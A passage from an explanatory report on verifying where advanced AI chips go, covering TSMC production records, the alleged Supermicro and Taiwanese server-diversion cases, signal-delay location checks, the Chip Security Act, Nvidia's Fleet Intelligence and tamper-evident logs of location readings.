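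Once an agreement between the US and China depended on TSMC's figures, either government might suspect the other of pressing the company to change them. A hash published years earlier would show that the figures predated the agreement. China might still not regard TSMC as neutral, given the company's American customers and China's claim to Taiwan. But the hash would at least limit what China had to take on trust, since TSMC could no longer revise its account of past production.

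Cankaya compares the scheme to Certificate Transparency, but a series of top values would let outsiders verify less than a certificate log does. They could not check that April's archive contained March's records unchanged unless TSMC also published a consistency proof. Without one, TSMC could commit to two unrelated lists, and nobody would know until it revealed them.

Inclusion proofs could also leak information about TSMC's production. Lot numbers, wafer numbers and positions follow a pattern, so TSMC would have to add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, as CONIKS does, to keep recipients from guessing the identifiers of neighbouring dies. The length of a proof also depends on the size of the archive. A proof with 24 hashes shows that the archive has more than 8.4 million entries, so TSMC would have to add dummy records if it wanted to hide its production volume.

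### What the published value would miss

The published value protects only the records that TSMC has already put in the archive.

| What happens | Does the published value expose it? |
|---|---|
| An insider changes or deletes a record after publication | Yes, if someone later checks that record or the whole archive |
| An insider deletes a record before TSMC publishes the value for that batch | No |
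| The factory never records a die | No |
| A smuggler diverts a chip and leaves its record alone | No, but it can help prove that TSMC made the chip |

TSMC could leave less time for deleting records before publication by publishing a value every day, but that would not help with dies the factory never recorded. Cankaya replies with what he calls a "somewhat contrived" scenario, in which somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had a strong reason to want them, and pressure TSMC into hiding them without any outsider or whistleblower noticing.

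This is a good answer for chips that TSMC has already made, but it is less convincing for future batches, because governments would have a stronger motive to hide chips once an agreement limited them. TSMC could leave 10,000 dies out of a batch in 2028 and publish a valid hash of the rest. To detect this, someone at the factory or a device on the production line would have to count the dies independently. Shavit suggests continuous video of key machines.

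The contents of TSMC's archive are also uncertain. Cankaya writes in the post's title that TSMC "most definitely" has the record, but first writes in the text that it has one "in all likelihood". Cankaya infers this from the age of the ECID standard and from a factory's need to track faults and yields (the share of dies that work). The inference is reasonable, but it does not establish how many years of identifiers TSMC has kept or whether it has them for every die. Publishing a hash of the archive would not resolve this, because nobody can tell from a hash whether the archive is complete.

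An auditor could test the record by buying chips on the open market, reading their identifiers and asking TSMC for inclusion proofs against a value it had published earlier. If 5 per cent of chips were missing from the record, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. This test would catch careless record-keeping. Anyone who had left chips out deliberately would probably not sell them to an auditor, so chips seized from smugglers would be a better sample for detecting deliberate omissions.

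Even a complete archive would not give the number of working accelerators, because the factory writes an identifier into each die before it is packaged with memory and mounted on a board. Some dies fail their tests, and some accelerators, such as Nvidia's B200, combine two processor dies. If TSMC recorded a million dies for a two-die product and 70 per cent of them worked, there would be enough for at most 350,000 accelerators. Inspectors who treated the million as a count of accelerators would search for hundreds of thousands that had never existed. A smuggler could also falsely claim that missing dies had been scrapped. To resolve this uncertainty, packaging companies would have to record which dies went into which product and account for the ones they threw away.

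TSMC's archive also leaves out chips from other manufacturers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists Samsung and Intel as the other main makers of advanced processors, and Chinese factories make processors for Huawei. In an agreement between the US and China, the archive would cover most of the chips that American companies design but few of those made in China. Other manufacturers could publish their own commitments, and a Chinese factory's would be as useful as TSMC's if inspectors could test it in the same way.

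### Signing each handover

The TSMC commitment covers only a chip's manufacture, not where it goes afterwards. To track later transfers, Cankaya points to 2019 work by Zhang and Guin, in which each company in the supply chain signs the chip's identifier when it hands the chip on. If chip K-003 from the example registry had gone through such a scheme, its maker would have signed a statement naming the chip and its buyer, Birch Labs. When Birch Labs sold the chip, it would have signed a similar statement naming Cedar Systems. Anyone with the chip and the two statements could read the identifier from the silicon, verify the signatures and trace K-003 back to the factory.

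As with the stricter policy in CONIKS, the custodian could not invent a sale without Birch Labs' signing key, though it could refuse to record one. If the buyer also had to sign, Birch Labs could not claim to have delivered chips that Cedar Systems never received. If K-003 were found with someone other than its recorded holder, investigators would start with the last company that had signed for it, following Shavit's rule that the most recent holder is responsible for missing chips.

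Signatures alone do not prevent a company from giving conflicting accounts of the same chip. Birch Labs could sign one statement that it had sold K-003 to Cedar Systems and another that it had sold it to Alder Cloud, then show them to different officials. Both signatures would be valid. The officials would discover the contradiction only if they compared the statements or if both statements had to appear in the same log.

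A seller could also hide a transfer by not signing for it. The gap in the chip's history would deter a bank or a university, but not a customer who already knew that the chip was smuggled. Shell companies like those in the December 2025 case could sign too, but their signatures would prove only that they had accepted the processors, not that they had kept them.

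## The Supermicro case: serial numbers in order, servers gone

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment in a case involving Supermicro, a California company that builds Nvidia's processors into servers. They accuse three people of conspiring to send servers to China without the licence that US law requires: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. A company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors say the company accepted servers but did not keep them.

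### What the US prosecutors allege

In the prosecutors' account, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed Company-1's executives to place the orders. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the US, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents to get the orders approved inside Supermicro, naming Company-1 as the end user, the party that would run the servers. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

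As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. Prosecutors claim that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which cites the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped Company-1 control what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

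Prosecutors allege that the defendants and their associates filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers so that auditors would have something to inspect. Supermicro's auditors visited one rented warehouse in August 2025. When the US Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for it, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

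### Pleas and denials

By October 2026, Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He pleaded under an agreement with prosecutors, and the court expects to sentence him on 8 September 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). His is the only conviction in the case so far. Sun admitted the offences but not necessarily every detail in the indictment, and his plea does not decide the case against the other two defendants.

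Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026, and *Super Micro Aktie*, an article on a German investors' site, reports that it began then. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the US allegations as unproven in court. Chang was a fugitive when Sun entered his plea. Supermicro stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant, which is correct, and its chief executive maintains that the three deceived the company.

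### Taiwan's charges

On 24 August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over a different set of servers containing Nvidia's B300 processors (Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026)). One worked for Nvidia and two for Supermicro. Exporting advanced chips to China is not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors charged eight with forgery and breach of trust, and the ninth with siphoning money from a company connected to the case, according to Domino Theory's *Taiwan chip smuggling indictments raise questions about corporate compliance and legal loopholes*. These charges are also unproven.

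Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary sells B300 servers only to approved buyers, who must promise not to pass them to sanctioned customers. An order of eight or more also triggers a site inspection led by Supermicro and Nvidia staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Flying Tiger Tech, a trading firm, obtained approval and ordered 130 servers through a distributor. It declared that it would install them in a Taiwanese data centre provided by Chief Telecom.

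The data centre was too small for 130 servers. The Nvidia manager, who allegedly knew of the plan, assured his superiors that the site had passed inspection. Prosecutors say that 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs flagged the other 56, which were bound for Japan, and they never left Taiwan.

Flying Tiger's president allegedly received $21.21 million in profit on the 74 servers, or about $287,000 per server. A smuggler making that much can afford replicas, forged leases and bribes, so a check that costs only a few thousand dollars per server to defeat will not deter anyone for long.

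### What a log would have changed

Suppose a chip log had been running since 2024, and Supermicro had entered every processor it sold by serial number, with signatures from seller and buyer. The Justice Department alleges that the smugglers put false statements into the records at the start and kept later events out of them. The log would have preserved those false statements, and the department describes no step in which the smugglers altered an old record.

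At the sale, Company-1 would have signed an entry naming itself as the end user, leaving a permanent record of who made that claim and when. Company-1 could not have said a year later that it had always described itself as a reseller, and an insider at Supermicro could not have replaced the original papers with better forgeries. If the log had also recorded compliance holds, somebody would have had to sign each decision to lift one. The log would be more useful to a foreign government, which has no power to search Supermicro's offices, than to US prosecutors, who can search emails and company files for such evidence.

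The sales entries would also have let a reader add up Company-1's purchases and ask where it planned to run so many servers. At about $500,000 each, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 servers. If each draws roughly 10 kilowatts, together they need 50 megawatts before cooling, as much as a large data centre. The alleged false leases suggest that Supermicro's staff doubted Company-1 had the capacity, or that the conspirators expected them to. An official with access to the log could have checked with the landlord and the electricity company, since neither stood to lose a sale.

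Even by the prosecutors' account, the servers were delivered to Company-1, so a signed receipt would have been accurate that day. It would have become misleading once the servers left the warehouse.

Nobody in the alleged scheme would have logged the onward shipment. The latest entry for each processor would still have named Company-1 as the holder, and every inclusion and consistency proof would have verified. The log could have helped only if somebody outside the scheme had found the servers in transit. A customs officer who opened an unmarked box could have looked up a serial number and found that the recorded holder had reported no transfer. In the Taiwanese case, a log that placed all 130 servers in a local data centre would have contradicted the export papers for Japan. But customs would have had to check the log, and 74 servers left Taiwan.

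The auditors arrived after the servers had gone. If they had looked up the serial numbers on the warehouse stickers in the log, they would have found a valid entry for each one naming Company-1, with a proof that nobody had altered it. The entries and proofs would have been correct, but the boxes would still have held replicas. The proofs could even have done harm by making the visit seem more rigorous than it was.

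The auditor would then have signed an entry confirming that the servers were there. Once the replicas were discovered, investigators could have used the log to find every other site the same auditor had approved. In Taiwan, the log would also have recorded the Nvidia manager's report that the site had passed, with his name and the date, and nobody at Nvidia or Supermicro could have quietly withdrawn it. Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese paper Digitimes, described a system "designed to track every unit" that insiders defeated. Investigators can use a log to identify those insiders afterwards, provided the rules make them sign for what they approve.

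### Three gaps between the record and the goods

A log of physical goods is incomplete if somebody never enters a chip or a holder never reports a transfer. It is inaccurate if an entry doesn't match the object in front of the inspector. In the US case, the unreported shipments to China left the log's entries out of date, and the replicas then made those entries look true.

The chips in both cases seem to have been on the seller's books, since Supermicro sold the servers through its normal channels. Missing records matter more for older chips and hidden production.

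| Check | Chip never entered | Transfer never reported | Entry untrue of the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused identifier, read electronically | Only if an inspector finds the chip | Only if an inspector finds the chip | Yes |
| Live cryptographic response | No | Partly, if combined with a location check | Yes, if the inspector rules out a relay |
| Independent count | Yes, at the factory | Yes, at the recorded holder's site | Only if the count excludes replicas |
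| Whistleblower | Yes, if someone talks | Yes, if someone talks | Yes, if someone talks |

Someone with a hair dryer can move a serial number sticker from one server to another, but can't move the identifier that the factory fuses into the silicon. A hollow replica has no die, so an auditor who had tried to read the identifier in even one replica would have discovered the fraud. For this check to work at scale, the registry must link the number on the outside of each server to the identifiers of the dies inside it. Otherwise, a smuggler could fill the warehouse with cheap or broken processors that have genuine identifiers of their own.

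With thousands of servers to inspect, the auditor can test only a sample, and has to choose it without the host's help. If Chang did control what auditors saw, he could have led them to a few real servers. A friendly auditor could also skip the test and report that it had succeeded. Supermicro or the registry could make that harder by requiring the auditor to submit the identifiers read from the dies, though someone with a copy of the sales records could enter those without testing anything.

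A live cryptographic response is harder to invent. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and enters the matching public key in the registry. The inspector then does the following:

1. The inspector picks a new random number and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The inspector checks the signature against the public key in the registry.

Because the number is new each time, the holder can't replay an old response, and an auditor who never visited can't make one up. But the response proves only that the chip is working somewhere. A replica could contain a small device that forwards the number over the internet to the real chip in China and sends back the signature. To rule this out, the inspector would have to cut the server's network connections or measure how long the response took to arrive. The location checks in the next section are based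 on that timing.

A chip also has to be switched on to respond to a check. Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers in warehouses, and a boxed server gives no response whether or not it is genuine. If a registry accepted "in storage" as an explanation, smugglers would have an easy excuse. The registry could instead list stored chips as unverified until an inspector had unpacked and started some of them, and refuse to approve further sales to a buyer with too many unverified chips.

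The August 2025 audit shows how a count can go wrong, because the auditors were examining replica servers supplied by the people they were checking. A count at the factory gate would be more reliable, since nobody would yet have had a chance to swap the servers. At a buyer's site, electricity use could give a rough independent count, because replicas would not draw 50 megawatts. This method would not work for servers in storage, and a buyer could inflate the figure by running other equipment.

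Smuggling on this scale also needs many people. In this case, people had to build thousands of replicas and repack the real servers. Taiwanese prosecutors charged people from seven companies in a case involving 74 machines. Anyone involved might become a whistleblower, who can expose all three gaps, including chips that no inspector would know to look for.

A log would make such a tip easier to test. Suppose a warehouse worker told officials that a truck had taken away 200 servers on 2 May. The officials could look up what Company-1 had reported for that date, and Company-1 could not rewrite its entries after learning of the tip. If the log showed no transfer, either the worker or the company would be wrong, and the officials would know which 200 servers to ask for. They would still have to inspect the servers in person, using a stronger check than matching serial numbers against a list.

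### How many chips smugglers have sent to China

The court cases give only a rough idea of the number of chips. The Justice Department values the diverted servers in dollars and does not count the processors in them. An FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers" in the department's release, but to "significant quantities" in a nearly identical release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

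The $500,000 per server used above is a rough estimate based on TNW (2026), which reports that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million, close to double the American price. The servers in the US case held B200, H100 and H200 processors, some of them older and cheaper, so their average price may have been nearer $300,000. A server of this type usually holds eight processors.

| Servers | Value or number | Approximate number of processors |
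|---|---|---|
| Sold to Company-1, 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion | 40,000 to 67,000 |
| Allegedly diverted, late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 8,000 to 14,000 |
| Allegedly sent to China in the Taiwanese case | 74 servers | 592 |

The first row is an upper limit for Company-1, because the Justice Department does not specify how much of the $2.5 billion worth of servers ended up in China. Even that figure could be far too low as an estimate of all smuggling, since it covers only one buyer. Prosecutors have brought other cases, such as the December 2025 case against a $160 million network, and Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases.

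In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the Justice Department's allegations are true, 10,000 looks too low for 2025, because Company-1 alone would have diverted about that many in a few weeks. The guess of hundreds of thousands reported in May 2026 covers purchases by Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China, so it should not be added to the smuggling figures.

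If 140,000 chips in a registry of ten million were in the wrong country, the custodian could still truthfully report that 98.6 per cent of its entries were correct. Those chips would be enough for several very large data centres. The range of the estimate also reflects how little anyone has recorded. Without a complete list of the chips sold, officials have to rely on seizures, market prices and accounts from people in the trade, where skilled smugglers leave few traces.

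## Location checks and vendor-held records: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say servers went to China while the paperwork still listed them in Southeast Asia. A location check can test such paperwork remotely by measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a message. By December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring some form of location check or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, and Nvidia had announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own monitoring software. Both measures would produce many location records, which the companies and agencies that keep them could alter.

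### Measuring distance by signal delay

The location check times the live cryptographic response described in the previous section. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number, measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive, and calculates how far away the chip could be.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

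300 × t/2 = 150t km

away. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers only about 200 km per millisecond, so a message sent by cable would give a tighter limit of 1,000 km. The looser limit is safer, because a cheat might have a radio or satellite link that is faster than cable. Any time the chip spends on signing also loosens the limit. If signing takes 3 milliseconds, the chip could appear to be up to 450 km farther away than it is.

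In the example registry, Cedar Systems listed chip K-005 in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,950 km from Singapore. If a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. Leaving a relay device in Johor would not help Cedar Systems, because the number and the signature would still have to travel about 3,900 km to Hainan and back, which takes at least 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

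*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares signal delay with two other ways to locate a chip. A chip could find its own position by GPS, but GPS signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have built a device to fake them for about $200. A verifier could also infer the location from the chip's internet address or from nearby networks, but this is about as easy to fake as GPS. Signal delay is less precise than either, with an accuracy of about 10 to 1,000 km, but much harder to fake.

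Brass and Aarne thought that chip companies could add the delay check in software, probably without new hardware, and that a system for catching smugglers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Engineers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

### Slow replies from honest chips

A quick reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, though the cities are about 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A delay of 356 milliseconds only limits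 the chip's distance to more than 50,000 km, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

Many chips would therefore fail the check even though they were where their owners had declared. After some experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne thought this might happen in more than half of cases. Suppose a registry covers 100,000 chips and smugglers have taken 1,400 of them to China, the same proportion as 140,000 in ten million. If half of the other chips fail the check, officials will have about 50,700 chips to investigate, fewer than 3 per cent of them smuggled. If only 5 per cent of the other chips fail, officials will have about 6,300 to investigate, more than a fifth of them smuggled. In practice the failures would cluster, because all the chips in one data centre share its internet connection, so one visit could clear thousands of them.

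More landmarks would reduce the failures. IAPS expects a few each to be enough for North America and Africa, which are far from China and Russia, but some cities in East Asia and eastern Europe to need their own. Gdańsk in Poland, for example, is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdańsk would have to receive a reply in less than 0.7 milliseconds, which is hard to achieve over the ordinary internet.

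### Cheating and blind spots

The owner of a chip can easily delay its replies, which can shift officials' estimate of exactly where it is. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which such delays moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. But delays don't help the owner if officials ask only for proof that the chip is not in China, because a slow reply doesn't provide that proof.

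Speeding up the replies is more useful to a smuggler. A private fibre line avoids congestion and detours, so it could make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. The line would not help against a limit based on the speed of light, but a smuggler could still beat that limit by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a device near the landmark, or by breaking into the landmark and changing its clock readings. In one study IAPS cites, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's estimated position by about 700 km.

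Brass and Aarne expected the check to deter ordinary companies and probably most shell companies, since a single mistake could expose them. A hostile state that didn't mind being caught would mainly face higher costs.

IAPS would treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious, but the buyer can still claim that it is switched off in storage. Some data centres also have no internet connection, for security reasons. The check measures only a chip's location, so K-005's record would show nothing wrong if a Chinese company rented the chip over the internet.

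### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen on tracking AI chips. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Feldgoise and his coauthors judged five kinds of location check by whether the results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods based on network addresses did not meet the security criterion.

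CSET compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and delay checks, by simulating more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. But Feldgoise told Tavenner that delay checks have serious limitations. CSET concluded that the most effective approach would probably combine delay checks with a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors could follow up on slow or missing replies and visit sites without an internet connection.

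### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, his version required high-performance AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that on 26 March 2026 the bill was cleared for a full House vote.

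*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes much of the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed that month. Under that version, a chip security mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's approved site count as one. The Commerce Department, which includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, would decide which mechanism to require. Delay checks are one option, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) mentions statements from the companies as another.

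The committee extended the deadlines:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
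| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027 and any stronger one as late as December 2030.

Rehman objects that the word "periodic" would allow audits on a fixed schedule, which would give a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The Supermicro allegations support this objection, since the defendants allegedly prepared replicas for a planned inspection. Commerce could make its inspections random, but the wording does not require it to.

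Under the March text's reporting rule, companies would have to tell the Bureau whenever a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country. If half of all compliant chips failed, as in the example above, the Bureau would receive far more reports than it could investigate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau's resources as "extremely constrained".

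Section 6(c) would allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every advanced chip exported from the US, which would amount to a chip registry run by a US agency. Rehman points out that this record-keeping is optional and argues that it should be mandatory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty.

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law. House and Senate leaders had approved attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Maggie Eastland reported this for Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources who said the chip bill had changed very little during the negotiations. Congress had not yet released the final text of the package or passed it, but passage was likely because Congress has passed a defence authorisation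 bill every year for half a century.

Eastland describes the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If the final text keeps both options, Commerce could accept inventory software, which CSET considers not secure enough.

### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, disputed this in an interview with MIT Technology Review. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could of course do it, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account of those discussions is the only one. The demonstration on H100s supports him on the basic technique, but it can't show how many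 correctly located chips would fail the check across thousands of data centres.

Nvidia also objected on security grounds, arguing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). A delay check doesn't need a kill switch, since the chip only has to sign a number. Nvidia's worry makes more sense if location checks lead to stronger controls. IAPS discusses chips that would stop working when nobody could verify their location, and Foster plans a separate bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. At the failure rate Brass and Aarne feared, an automatic shutdown would disable many legitimate chips.

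The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, tells critics who fear government surveillance that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That matches the May 2025 version, but the March 2026 version would also require reports of failed checks and let Commerce keep its own record of every exported chip. The Fund also says the bill mandates no particular technology, so an offline data centre could have on-site audits instead.

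Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the bill does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Feldgoise also describes a complicated trade, in which a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. But he treats this as a reason to check locations, because every sale is an opportunity for smuggling and a delay check works without the intermediaries' cooperation.

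### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a free service for monitoring Nvidia processors in data centres. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) explains that the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send readings to a cloud service that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia originally promoted the service as a way to monitor performance, temperature and power use. It also keeps an inventory of the customer's processors and sends alerts about faults.

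Nvidia estimates the location of processors from these readings and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The service can also check cryptographically that a processor is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. This works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors, but not on the older Hopper processors, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200, which were part of the shipments in the Supermicro case, are Hopper processors.

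The service was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Converge Digest reported that the company emphasised that it contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. By early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol before they could become official partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips.

On 30 November, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI processors) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*). Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, and it hopes the measures will help against smuggling, according to Martin (2026),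 in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. One Nvidia reseller told Martin that it would gladly promise to install the software if that helped its customers in Malaysia get approval for chips.

Customers can use Fleet Intelligence to prove the identity and location of their processors, and the Bureau of Industry and Security uses these records in its audits. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and has not explained exactly how it will verify locations for the audits. Nvidia has also not announced any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Without those details, nobody outside the company can judge whether the location readings would meet CSET's standard for a delay check or are closer to the inventory software that failed it.

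Coverage is limited too. Nvidia says the service monitors more than 100,000 data-centre processors, while Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025. The neocloud rule will raise the number of monitored processors, but it doesn't apply to companies that buy chips for their own use. A front company set up to divert servers could claim to be buying them for its own use, or never switch them on.

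### Malaysia's request for a list

On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the US for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysian customs needed the names to create records in a public registry and to monitor whether anyone re-exported the equipment.

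Malaysia is one of the five countries for which the US rule of November 2026 requires an export licence, so Washington is relying on Malaysia to stop chips from being sent on to other countries. Nvidia has records of its direct customers, and the Bureau receives licence applications and monthly reports. Malaysian officials, who can search a warehouse in Johor or stop a container at the port, have neither set of records. As the Taiwanese case showed, customs officers can stop servers at the border if they have a reason to look. Malaysia could build its own list from import declarations, but a shipment declared as ordinary computer equipment might not appear on it.

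### A log of location readings

Whoever holds location records may have reasons to change them. Nvidia earns money from the customers it monitors, and readings it ignored could later embarrass it or expose it to legal claims. A customer might press Nvidia to correct an awkward reading. The Bureau might prefer that nobody learn how long it held a warning before acting.

Suppose a vendor checks K-005 from Singapore once a day and enters each result in an append-only log:

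| Date | Round trip | Greatest possible distance from Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 3 ms | 450 km |
| 12 April | 3 ms | 450 km |
| 13 April | No reply | Unknown |
| 14 April | No reply | Unknown |
| 15 April | 41 ms | 6,150 km |

The reading of 15 April doesn't prove that the chip left Johor, because a change in the data centre's internet connection could produce the same reading. But IAPS suggests that regulators investigate when a chip's usual delay suddenly changes, and two days of silence make the change more suspicious.

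If an auditor asked for these records in May, a vendor with an ordinary database could replace the last three entries with readings of 3 milliseconds. With an append-only log, the edited entries would not match the tree heads that the vendor signed and witnesses countersigned each evening in April. The auditor could also detect whether Nvidia, a customer or an agency had deleted old readings. Detecting deletions matters for Fleet Intelligence because its documentation covers "retention settings", according to *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* (2026), a wiki page about the product. Such settings usually control how long a service keeps its data.

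The auditor can spot gaps in the log only if the vendor has to enter a result for every chip every day, including "no reply". If K-005 had no entry for 13 April, the vendor could add one in May and backdate it, but it would come after all the April entries, and no April tree head would cover it.

A tree head proves that a reading existed by a certain evening, but the vendor could have collected the chip's signature weeks earlier, while the chip was still in Johor. To prevent this, the landmark could combine its random number with that morning's tree head and send the result to the chip. Nobody could have known that tree head in advance, so the chip must have signed between the morning and evening tree heads.

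Fixed dates would also help with the reporting rule in the Chip Security Act, which gives companies a reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before reporting a failure. With the log above, the vendor could not claim in June that the trouble had started in May. If the Bureau had to log its receipt of each report, it could not deny having received a warning.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, shows why such dates could matter. US and Singaporean authorities have investigated the company for more than a year over suspected diversion, and it denies wrongdoing. Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed in autumn 2026 and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the processors it had deployed. If Nvidia had logged each count at the time, investigators could confirm its date and the total recorded. They would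 still need to check whether the processors existed and whether they remained where they were counted.

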